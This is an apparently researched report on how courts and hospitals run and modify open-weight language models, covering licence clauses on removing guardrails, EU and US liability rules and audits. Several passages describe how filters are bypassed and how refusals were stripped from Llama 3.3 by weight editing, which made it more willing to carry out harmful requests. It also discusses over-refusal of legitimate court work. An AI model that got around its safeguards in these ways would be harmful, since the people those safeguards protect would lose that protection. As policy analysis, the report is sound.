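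At 15%, a reviewer would read about 167 harmless requests for each real case and would probably soon start dismissing flags without reading them. Blocking every flagged request would save the reviewer's time, but it would stop about 1,500 legitimate requests a month. The filter would then refuse more than twice as often as Llama 3.3 did on the hardest passages in the Swiss test, and the court would still have the problem it wanted to solve.

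The court could reduce the wrong flags by writing a separate policy for the criminal division. If that brought the rate of wrong flags back to 2%, reviewers would again have about 209 flags to check. Exempting the division would be simpler, but then nobody would notice misuse by the people with access to the most sensitive files.

A second, slower check could also help. If it kept 90% of the real cases and dismissed 90% of the wrong flags, the 1,508 flags would shrink to about 158, including 8 real cases. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two classifiers are likely to misjudge the same texts.

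A sensible starting point is the time reviewers have. A court that can spare ten hours a month can read 200 flags, so it needs a wrong-flag rate just under 2%. It can measure the rate by running the filter for a month without letting it block anything. Measuring how much misuse the filter catches is harder because nobody sees the cases it misses, so the court would have to send test requests of its own.

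### What the outer layers cannot protect

All these layers are part of the system around the model, so an employee who copies the weights onto a drive and takes them home gets the model without them. The copy has only the refusals from its training. If a court chose a permissive model for its criminal work, the copy would refuse very little. Anyone can already download the original model from the internet, so the loss matters most if the institution has fine-tuned the model on confidential files or changed its refusals.

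An administrator can switch the filters off or bypass them by sending requests directly to the model. The institution can make this harder by requiring two people to approve any change and by storing the logs where the administrator can't alter them. These measures don't help if management wants the filters off.

Filters can also fail while they are switched on. Kang and colleagues found that all 19 filters remained vulnerable to requests optimised to get past them. Most employees wouldn't go to this trouble, but a determined insider might.

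Alternatively, an institution can write its refusals into the model's weights, so that every copy includes them. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested this on six models with five categories of harmful request. The edited models refused between 14% and 93% of harmful requests, depending on the model and category, and between 0.6% and 12.8% of harmless ones. Refusal rates for harmful requests were lowest in health, so a hospital would gain the least. Anyone who has the weights can also change them again, as the Swiss experiment did with Meta's refusals.

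## What do model licences say about changing safety behaviour?

A licence is the developer's permission to copy, run and modify a model, and anyone who edits the weights to add or remove refusals normally relies on one. Some developers attach an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and a few also restrict changes to the safeguards. When a model runs on premises, the developer has no account to suspend, so its only formal means of control is the licence.

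### How NVIDIA added a guardrail clause and dropped it

Between 2024 and 2026, NVIDIA added a rule about guardrails to the licence for its open-weight models, softened the rule, and then left it out of its newer licences.

The first version of NVIDIA's Open Model License, published in June 2024, had no such rule (NVIDIA, 2024). It prohibited unlawful uses, such as illegal surveillance, but otherwise let people use and modify the models freely.

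By 28 April, NVIDIA (2025) had added a clause on safety guardrails to its model licence. A user's rights "will automatically terminate" if the user bypasses, disables, circumvents or reduces the efficacy of a safety guardrail in the model. The clause also covers encryption and digital rights management, so the drafters may have had ordinary software protections in mind. But NVIDIA's definition of the model includes the learnt weights, so a refusal trained into those weights plausibly counts as a guardrail.

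This rule was harsh for institutions that fine-tune. It didn't require intent, and NVIDIA didn't have to notice the breach or send a warning, so a hospital that accidentally weakened a model's refusals could have lost its licence without knowing. The Models Community License, a separate licence that NVIDIA (2025) issued the same month, outright prohibited bypassing guardrails.

On 24 October, NVIDIA (2025) softened the clause so that users lost their rights under the licence only if they removed a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". This is much closer to what a court or hospital needs, because it allows an institution to replace an obstructive refusal with another safeguard.

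But NVIDIA didn't define "substantially similar". Suppose a criminal court replaced a model's trained refusals with a policy classifier that let staff translate anything in a case file but blocked requests for help with a crime. The classifier would suit the use case, but it would permit much of what the model used to refuse, and an administrator could switch it off. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the classifier was substantially similar to the refusals it replaced.

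The clause is absent from the Nemotron licence that NVIDIA (2025) issued in December and from the Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA (2026) released in April. These nearly identical texts also omit the earlier ethics terms and make the licence irrevocable, though users still lose their rights if they sue anyone over patents or copyright in the model.

NVIDIA then moved to another organisation's licence. On 28 May, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced that NVIDIA would use the foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 licence for future releases of four model families. OpenMDW lets people deal in a model "without restriction", but anyone who passes the model on must keep the licence and notices with it. By August, NVIDIA had adopted it for 19 models, according to *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the foundation's request to have OpenMDW recognised as an open-source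 licence.

| Date | Licence | If a user bypasses a guardrail | Revocable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Open Model License | No rule | Yes, on stated grounds |
| April 2025 | Open Model License | Rights end automatically | Yes, on stated grounds |
| October 2025 | Open Model License | Rights end automatically, unless the user has a similar guardrail | Yes, on stated grounds |
| December 2025 | Nemotron Open Model License | No rule | No |
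| April 2026 | Open Model Agreement | No rule | No |
| May 2026 | OpenMDW-1.1 | No rule | No general right to revoke |

The newest licence may not cover the model an institution runs. NVIDIA names the licence on each model's page, and NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August under OpenMDW-1.1. But in June 2026 NVIDIA's catalogue still listed a model under the Open Model License, so the guardrail clause was still in use. The same listing also pointed to Google's terms for Gemma models. A model built on another developer's work can carry both developers' terms.

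It is also unclear which wording applies to someone who downloaded a model before October 2025. The April licence provides for updates that "comply with legal and regulatory requirements", and NVIDIA's softer clause may not qualify as one. An institution should therefore save the licence text with the weights and check whether the developer has since offered better terms. *NVIDIA Updates Nemotron 3 122B License, Removes Deployment Restrictions*, a short summary of a Reddit discussion, reports that NVIDIA offered better terms for Nemotron 3 Super.

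### The terms of the models institutions run

Most of the models that appear in the studies of courts and hospitals have no rule against removing safeguards.

| Model | Licence | Restrictions on use | Rule on removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 (Meta) | Llama Community License | Long acceptable use policy | Forbids circumventing or removing safety measures |
| Gemma 3 and earlier (Google) | Gemma Terms of Use | Prohibited use policy | Forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters |
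| Gemma 4 (Google) | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | Users must obey the law | None |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Apache 2.0, with an acceptable use policy | Policy mainly concerns personal data and legal claims | None |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | MIT | None | None |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (NVIDIA) | OpenMDW-1.1 | None | None |

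Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source licences that let people use and modify the licensed material for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences, doesn't accept restrictions on fields of use, so a licence with an acceptable use policy can't qualify as open source.

Mistral released its Large 3 model under Apache 2.0, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a version of the MIT licence with an extra condition for very large commercial services. Institutions that want the newer Mistral Large 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro should read the licence that comes with the download, because developers sometimes change their terms between versions.

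Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* bind users of versions before Gemma 4 to its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which the company can update. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 so that developers wouldn't have to deal with "prescriptive terms of service" (*Gemma 4*, 2026). The change affects only those who download the weights. According to a reply on Google's developer forum, people who use Gemma 4 through the company's own service are still subject to its service terms and prohibited use policy (Dawid_M, *GEMMA API. Important question*). An institution that moves Gemma 4 from Google's service to its own premises is therefore no longer subject to the use policy or the monitoring.

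A court whose Llama model refuses requests could switch to Gemma 4 or Qwen3, which refused almost nothing when Kucherenko and colleagues tested them on real Swiss judgments. Both are licensed under Apache 2.0, so the court would no longer be bound by Llama's rule against removing refusals. Apache 2.0 would also allow the court to train Gemma to stop adding disclaimers, or to edit gpt-oss to refuse less.

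### Did the Swiss experiment breach Llama's licence?

Wuhrmann and colleagues edited Llama 3.3 but don't discuss its licence. The licence, which appears in full in Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, requires users to follow an acceptable use policy. That policy bars them from using the model to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or to enable functions that Meta has disabled. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same rule.

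On a plain reading, the edit falls under this rule. Meta calls the training that produces refusals safety fine-tuning, and the researchers deliberately removed those refusals. The edit also did much more than reduce over-refusal, since it made the model far more willing to carry out harmful requests.

The rule can also be read more narrowly. Meta's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct* (2024) lists it as the eighth item under the heading "Violate the law or others' rights", so a court could decide that it covers only removals that are unlawful or infringe somebody's rights. The rule also concerns what people use Llama *to do*, which fits using Llama to attack another system's safeguards better than changing Llama itself.

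Meta's licence gives users the right to modify the model, and the model's documentation puts developers "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Meta also writes that it worked on reducing refusals of harmless requests. A court that reduces refusals further to get a faithful translation of a judgment could fairly claim to be continuing that work.

These arguments are reasonable, but Meta might well reject them. The word "including" before the list suggests that Meta counts each item as a violation in itself, and "functionality disabled by Meta" most naturally means functions of Llama. A cautious institution would assume that it needs permission to remove refusals. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites government agencies and others whose use is prohibited or doubtful to write in, and Meta promises to consider each request individually. In November 2024 Meta made a much larger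 exception when it opened Llama to American national-security agencies, although its policy forbids military use.

Milder remedies raise the same question. The longest system prompt that Wuhrmann and colleagues tried told the model not to refuse or add warnings. That is also a deliberate attempt to get around trained behaviour, yet most institutions tailor a model by adjusting its system prompt. The rule is far too broad if it covers system prompts. If it doesn't, Meta hasn't explained how they differ from the changes it prohibits.

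The licensee's identity could matter too. Three of the study's four authors list the company Surelio.ai as an affiliation, and only Brunner lists the court. If Surelio made the edit and passed the model to the court, it would also have had to supply a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama".

If Meta found a breach, it could end the licence, and the court would then have to delete both its edited copy of Llama and the original model.

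### How would a developer find out?

Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded model unless the user sends or publishes it. It may know who has the model, because people who download Llama 3.3 from Hugging Face give their name, country, affiliation and job title. But Meta can't tell from the form what they did with the model afterwards, and someone else could have copied it from them without filling in the form.

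*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models (2024)* describes other ways developers enforce their policies. They penalise users by limiting their requests or closing their accounts, which works only in a hosted service. They also remove forbidden material from the training data and train the model to decline forbidden requests. Trained refusals still work on an isolated network, so an institution that removes them takes away the developer's last practical means of enforcement.

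A developer would probably learn of a breach from a person or a document. An employee might report it to the address Meta provides for violations, or a journalist might find it in procurement records. The Swiss edit is public only because the people involved published a paper about it.

A licensor doesn't necessarily act when an institution publicly describes a use that may breach its licence. Meta doesn't license its multimodal models, which read images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies based there, and its FAQ lists Llama 3.2 among the affected versions. The university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, has openly described running Llama 3.2-Vision for hundreds of staff. This may be permitted, because a public hospital may not count as a "company" or Meta may have given permission. But the example shows how easily an institution can run into a licence term unrelated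 to its reasons for choosing a model.

### What could the developer do about it?

No developer is widely reported to have sued an institution, or ended its licence, for removing a model's refusals. Difficulty detecting such changes does not seem to fully explain this. Wuhrmann and colleagues tested an edited Llama 3.3 that someone else had made publicly available for download, and Meta could have found that version as easily as they did.

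If a developer sued, it would first have to establish which right the user had infringed. Copyright protects works that people create, and courts have yet to settle whether it covers weights, which an automated process produces. If it does, the developer has a fairly strong position, at least in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that someone who breaks the conditions of a free software licence can be liable for copyright infringement. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the developer has to rely on the licence as a contract and show what it lost. It would have lost almost no money over a free model on an internal network, so an order to stop using the model would be worth more to it than damages.

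Public bodies are harder to sue. They can usually make binding contracts, so a court or agency isn't free to ignore a licence, but the remedies may be limited:

- A copyright owner can sue the US federal government for compensation but can't get an order that stops the use.
- American states have kept most of their immunity from copyright suits, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020). This could protect a state court or a state university hospital.
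- Foreign states have immunity in American courts for their public functions but not for commercial activity. A judge would have to decide which of these describes a translation tool for a supreme court.

Under Meta's licence, disputes go to California courts. If Meta won there against the Swiss court and tried to enforce the judgment in Switzerland, the last appeal could go to the Federal Supreme Court itself. A company seems unlikely to pursue this over a translation tool.

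Meta's licence and all of NVIDIA's own licences, including those without a guardrail clause, also require users to cover the developer's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. Some public bodies can't agree to this. American federal agencies, for example, generally may not promise to pay an unlimited sum that Congress hasn't approved. A hospital's lawyers may find this term more worrying than the rule on refusals, because it applies even if nobody changes the model.

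### Are restrictive terms still useful?

A term that a developer will probably never enforce can still influence a careful institution. Courts and hospitals have lawyers who read licences, and a rule against removing safeguards gives those lawyers a reason to question the engineers before they edit the model. If the institution then asks for permission, it has to write down what it wants to change and why. Prompting such scrutiny is one purpose of publishing usage rules. *Stanford CRFM's Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models (2024)* traces the practice among closed developers to 2022, when OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs recommended terms that prohibit material harm to individuals and communities.

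NVIDIA's October wording goes further by requiring an institution that removes a guardrail to ask whether it has a comparable one that suits its work. A hospital could copy this standard into its own rules and apply it to every model it runs, including those under Apache 2.0.

Developers also have more power over companies that sell their models to others. A reseller advertises its product, and Meta's licence requires it to display the words "Built with Llama" and pass on the terms. If it sold an edited model to fifty courts, Meta could easily find it and threaten its business. Customers might also refuse to buy a product whose licence was in doubt. Developers and their commercial partners can agree on different terms in private, so the public terms may not be the only ones that apply.

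A legal restriction on changing safety behaviour mostly restrains people who were already careful. Criminals who want a model without refusals can download one and ignore the licence. A court that wants to translate rape judgments may give up on a sensible edit to the model, or wait for a foreign company to approve it under unpublished criteria.

The rule may not preserve the safeguards, because an institution that can't edit Llama can lawfully switch to a model that refuses very little from the start, or edit one released under Apache 2.0. Either way, the developer loses a user without keeping any refusals in place. A restriction would have more effect if every major developer adopted it, but Google and NVIDIA have both moved away from such restrictions.

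Institutions have another reason to prefer the newer licences. A hospital needs to know that it can keep using a model it has validated, and NVIDIA's April 2025 terms could have ended that right suddenly. Under OpenMDW the hospital keeps the right, but it accepts the model without any warranty and is solely responsible for checking it.

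## Who is legally answerable once an institution has changed a model?

A licence is an agreement between the developer and the institution, so other laws determine who must compensate a patient or defendant whom the model harms. Safety regulation determines who must test and document a system before anyone uses it. An institution that changes a model often takes on more responsibility under these laws, but how much depends mainly on what it uses the model for.

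### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An institution can be both a provider and a deployer.

The roles matter most for high-risk systems, those whose use could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document it and complete a formal assessment before use. The deployer has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions, having trained people oversee the system and keeping its logs for at least six months.

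The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a page on the European Commission's help site, gives the current text of the rule on changing roles. A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already in use or on the market,
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards,
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

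Suppose a court buys a system for drafting judgments and edits its weights to stop refusals. The edit is a substantial modification if the original provider's assessment didn't plan for it and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, which include accuracy. The Swiss edit of Llama 3.3 made the model less truthful, so a similar edit could qualify for that reason alone. It is still unclear which edits count. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June.

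A court could become a provider by changing a chatbot's purpose, without changing the model's weights, if it told its judges to draft their reasoning with an ordinary chatbot.

Article 25 is written for cases where someone else has already supplied a finished system. An institution that downloads weights has only a model, and must add at least a chat window to make it a system. If it builds the system itself and runs it under its own name, it appears to be a provider from the start. The Bonn radiology system seems to fit this description, although the hospital classed itself as a deployer. Being a provider rather than a deployer has few consequences unless the use is high-risk.

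When a deployer takes over as provider of a system, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system. The original provider must still hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A court that builds a high-risk tool on Qwen3 would therefore seem to need an agreement with Alibaba on information and technical help, and the Apache licence that comes with the download offers neither.

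### Which court work is high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how the Commission interprets this entry. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning.

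| Task | Position in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment or parts of one | High-risk |
| Suggesting precedents that fit the facts of a case | High-risk |
| Summarising the key arguments in a hearing transcript | Possibly high-risk |
| Building a timeline of events recorded in the evidence | Not high-risk |
| Transcribing a hearing | Not high-risk |
| Anonymising judgments or documents | Not high-risk |
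| Improving the style of a judgment that a judge has written | Not high-risk |
| Translating evidence | No example given |

Translation resembles transcription because both put the same content into another form. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* acknowledges that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but leaves transcription out of the high-risk category because the software isn't meant to analyse anything.

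However, the European Commission considers a system likely to be high-risk if it assigns meaning to legal sources or resolves ambiguities in them, and translators do this constantly. For example, a German police report might say "er habe sie geschlagen". The verb form shows that the officer is reporting what someone else said, so translating it as "he hit her" would present an allegation as fact.

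A tool that only translates is probably outside the category, because the passage on ambiguity concerns legal research. But many courts would offer translation through a general chat window. If the provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the system's purpose. In the EU, a rule like the Swiss court's "No Drafting!" could therefore have legal effect if the instructions and training materials contain the same rule. Having a judge check the output can't replace such a rule, because human involvement doesn't take a use off the high-risk list.

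The German justice ministries' planned model combines two tasks from different rows of the table. Producing a timeline alone would not be high-risk, but drafting the facts section of a judgment probably would be. The European Commission assesses connected functions together, so the whole tool would probably be high-risk. The authorities building it would then have a provider's duties even if they never fine-tuned the model.

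These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, this year's amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those used by courts (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

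Switzerland is not in the EU, so the Act doesn't govern the Federal Supreme Court's ordinary work. The Act can cover a foreign system whose output people use in the EU, but a ruling in a case between Swiss parties would rarely meet that condition.

### A threshold measured in computation

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, regardless of their use. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify who is responsible after someone fine-tunes such a model.

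The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat anyone who modifies a model as a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission's indicator for such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

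A common formula estimates training computation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

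A third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Now suppose a court fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, equivalent to 10,000 case files of 10,000 tokens each:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is 50,000 times below the threshold. The court would have to train on five trillion tokens to reach it. Freshfields explains that if a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for models without systemic risk. The court's fine-tuning would still be about 800 times too small to reach that threshold.

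The threshold spares hospitals and courts a lot of paperwork when they make minor changes to a model, but it is a poor measure of changes to safety. The Swiss edit made Llama 3.3 far more likely to carry out harmful requests, and weight editing needs little or no training. An institution can therefore reverse much of a model's safety behaviour without taking on any of these duties.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the one-third figure as indicative, so a regulator might still argue that a small edit made a significant change. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and ties those circumstances to the one-third figure. Even if a modifier did become a provider, its duties would cover only the modification. They consist largely of documentation and would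 not oblige anyone to restore the refusals.

### Liability for a defective product

Regulatory duties don't by themselves compensate anyone. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, sets the EU's new rules on compensation and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

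Free and open-source software is exempt from the directive only if it is "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". Apertus has a good claim to this exemption, because public institutions developed it and released it openly. Llama has a weak claim, because its licence restricts how people may use it and Meta's download form on Hugging Face asks for personal data. The directive treats supply in exchange for personal data as commercial unless the data serve only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Google and Alibaba use a true open-source licence for Gemma 4 and Qwen3, but a court could still decide that they release models to support their businesses.

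Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If product-safety law doesn't define a substantial modification for that product, the directive sets two conditions. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

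The table applies the three EU tests to an edit like the Swiss one, assuming that an institution in the EU made it.

| Rules | What matters about the change | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Computation, compared with the original training | No new duties |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Effect on compliance or intended purpose | Possibly substantial, but only if the tool is high-risk |
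| Product Liability Directive | Unforeseen change that alters or increases the danger | Probably substantial |

The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" could leave developers with permissive licences liable for other people's modifications. Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a modification if it authorises or consents to it, and Apache 2.0 allows any modification. A claimant could therefore argue that Google remains responsible for an edited Gemma. Google would reply that general permission isn't consent to a particular edit. Meta would have a better defence because Llama's terms forbid removing safety measures. That rule might protect Meta from claims by people an institution harms, even if Meta never enforces it against institutions.

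The directive also applies only to commercial activity, which probably excludes a court's internal tool. A public hospital's tool is less likely to be excluded. The recitals, which explain how to read the directive, say that products made for a publicly funded service still have "an economic or business character".

A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product it didn't affect. Someone who replaced a car's seats can show that they didn't touch the brakes. An institution that edits weights would find this much harder, because a change aimed at refusals can also affect truthfulness.

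The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. So it covers a wrong dose that injures a patient, but usually not a mistranslation that loses someone a lawsuit. A defendant might also argue that a wrong answer is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice used similar reasoning under the old directive when it rejected a claim over bad health advice in an Austrian newspaper. The court has not ruled on whether this reasoning applies to text generated by a model.

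### Negligence and immunity in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's roles. A person harmed by a changed model would normally sue for negligence, and would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. A hospital that removed refusals and gave the model to clinicians without retesting its answers about doses would struggle to show that it had been careful, whereas good test results and a written reason for the change would help its defense.

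The developer could argue that the institution's edit caused the harm, since many states recognise substantial alteration after sale as a defence to product liability. Courts also have not settled whether a model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI over the design of its chatbot app, but Character.AI ran the service itself. No American court is known to have ruled on harm from an open-weight model whose refusals an institution had removed.

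Some state laws already bear on these cases:

- In California, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, from a law known as AB 316, has applied since January 2026.
- Also in California, health facilities must label AI-generated messages to patients about clinical matters, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. A hospital that stops a model from adding disclaimers may therefore have to add one of its own.
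- Texas prohibits people from developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime. The law took effect in January 2026, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. An edit meant to help clerks translate court files would lack the necessary intent.

AB 316 comes closest to addressing changed models, because it expressly covers those who modify them. It removes a defense, but claimants still have to prove their case.

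Public institutions have further protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for the negligence of federal employees, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment. An agency could plausibly argue that choosing a permissive model was such a decision. This protection does not apply if an employee breaks a specific mandatory rule, as the Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). An agency that requires staff to test every edited model is therefore easier to sue when they skip the test than an agency with no such rule. States have their own immunities, which vary widely.

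Judges have the strongest protection. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a teenage girl without a hearing was immune from her claim for damages. Court staff don't always share this immunity. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the Supreme Court denied it to a court reporter who had failed to produce a transcript, because recording what people say doesn't involve the kind of discretion a judge exercises. Someone who runs a court's translation software arguably does similar work, but no reported decision appears to have addressed the comparison.

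### Following one mistranslation

Suppose an outside company edits a model and installs it at a supreme court. The model translates a witness statement and turns "she said he had hit her" into "he hit her". A judge relies on the translation, the court upholds the conviction, and the defendant spends six months in prison before his lawyer discovers the mistake.

He would first want to correct the ruling. In Switzerland, a party can ask the Federal Supreme Court to revise its judgment if the court overlooked important facts in the file. The original statement is in the file, so the request might succeed. But the party must normally file the request within 30 days of receiving the full judgment, and the error in this example took six months to surface. If a revised judgment clears him, he can claim compensation for his imprisonment without showing that a model was involved.

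The developer would be hard to hold liable because it didn't edit the model, choose the task or see the text. The defendant would also have to show that the edit or some earlier defect caused the mistake. The Swiss experiment would be weak evidence for this, because translation quality hardly changed after the edit, and the original model might have produced the same sentence. Under the EU directive, he couldn't be compensated for time in prison or lost wages alone, so he would need a recognised psychological injury or some other covered harm.

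The company that edited and installed the model (the integrator) is easier to hold liable. It acted commercially, so under the directive it would probably count as the manufacturer of the edited version, though the same limits on damage apply. The court could also sue it for breach of contract if it promised accurate translations. In the United States, an integrator might rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which protects some contractors that follow precise government specifications and warn of dangers they know about. Judges have applied that defence mainly to military equipment. The defence would be stronger for an integrator that removed refusals on an agency's detailed instructions than for one that chose the method itself.

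The court as an institution decided to use the edited model, but the law protects final judgments from being reopened through claims for damages. The Swiss federal government is liable for harm that its officials unlawfully cause, even when the officials are not at fault, but a claimant can't use such a case to challenge a final judgment. Germany generally compensates people for a wrongful judgment only if the judge's breach of duty was a crime. Under the Court of Justice's 2003 *Köbler* ruling, EU countries must also compensate people when a court of last instance manifestly breaches EU law. An ordinary translation error would rarely meet that standard.

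The judge who relied on the translation is unlikely to pay anything. In Switzerland the defendant can sue only the state, which can recover money from the official if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. An American judge would be immune. A negligence claim against a federal technician would normally proceed against the United States instead.

A hospital has no final judgment to protect it. If its edited model mistranslated a discharge letter and a patient was injured by taking ten times the right dose, the EU directive would cover the injury. The hospital could be liable as a manufacturer if the edit was substantial, and for negligence under national law if staff failed to check the letter. The patient could also ask a judge to order the hospital to disclose evidence about the model. If the hospital refused, the judge would presume the product was defective.

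In the court case, the defendant might never learn that a model had translated the statement. The judgment would quote the witness in the language of the proceedings and need not mention the software. The AI Act will give people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to certain decisions about them, but that right won't help the defendant if translation isn't classed as high-risk.

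## How can an outsider check what an institution has changed?

On 4 May 2026 the Swiss Federal Audit Office published an audit of AI at the Federal Supreme Court. It covered ChatTF and the software that checks the anonymisation of judgments, and it appears to be the only published audit of a court's own chat system. The auditors mainly asked whether AI makes the court more efficient. They also asked whether its use of AI is trustworthy and whether other federal courts could benefit from working with it.

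The Swiss Federal Audit Office's summary lists these questions but contains no findings, recommendations or reply from the court. It doesn't mention refusals or changes to a model's weights. The public learned about the edited Llama model the following month, from the paper by Wuhrmann and colleagues.

The questions could still have led the auditors to refusals, because a clerk who has to send a request three times, or translate a passage by hand, is working less efficiently. An edit that makes a model less truthful affects whether anyone should trust it. But auditors could answer both questions reasonably well without checking which weights the court runs.

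### What auditors have looked at so far

The Swiss audit office (EFK in German) is fairly positive about AI. In the foreword to its *Jahresbericht 2025*, its director, Pascal Stirnimann, writes that the office's AI audits deliberately focus on opportunities, because he doesn't want to stifle good ideas over possible risks. He adds that agencies must still set goals and measure whether they reach them. AI is the main theme of the office's *Jahresprogramm 2026*, which emphasises whether the technology delivers its promised benefits. An institution might do well in such an audit by showing that an edited model saves time, even if nobody had measured the edit's other effects.

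Swiss policy offers a basis for asking about changes. In its plan for AI in government, the *Umsetzungsplan zur KI-Strategie der Bundesverwaltung*, the Federal Chancellery expects agencies to control their AI systems over the whole life cycle, which would include any change to the weights. However, the chancellery wrote the plan for the federal administration, and the Federal Supreme Court administers itself.

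Austria's court of audit, the Rechnungshof, examined more systems in less depth. Its report *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025) covers four ministries and the government's computing centre. The auditors counted 35 AI applications and projects as of June 2024. They also found that the government had no current overview of its own AI, which matters because an auditor can't examine a modified model that nobody has listed.

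The auditors also compared the ministries' descriptions of their applications with AI-specific criteria. According to the Rechnungshof's *Vertrauenswürdige KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), many descriptions lacked a risk classification or any reference to AI-specific standards. Four of the five bodies had no binding rules on how staff should use AI, and only the finance ministry had staff trained to work on AI. The auditors recommended a standard procedure for introducing AI, with risk assessments, certification and controls throughout the life cycle.

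These recommendations are sensible, but an auditor who works from written descriptions won't find an undocumented edit. Much of the software also had no refusals to remove, because the finance ministry mainly used AI to make predictions from historical data.

Auditors can look more closely at the technology when they choose to. When the Swiss office audited the planned national electronic identity, it assessed the technical security and found that the public test version only partly matched the intended final system. Language models pose the same problem because the model someone tested may not be the one staff use.

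### Is it still the developer's model?

An auditor, or anyone else, can check whether two copies of a model's weights are identical by comparing their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, which SHA-256, a common standard, usually writes as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

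Hugging Face displays SHA-256 hashes for the weight files it hosts. An auditor can calculate the hashes of the files on the institution's server and compare them with the published ones. This takes minutes and requires no understanding of how the model works.

If the hashes match, the institution has the developer's original files. If they don't, the files have changed, but the change may be harmless. Institutions often compress a model to fit on a smaller machine, which changes the hash even when nobody meant to alter the refusals. The institution should therefore keep the original download and a record of how it converted the file, so that the auditor can repeat the conversion and check that it produces the same result.

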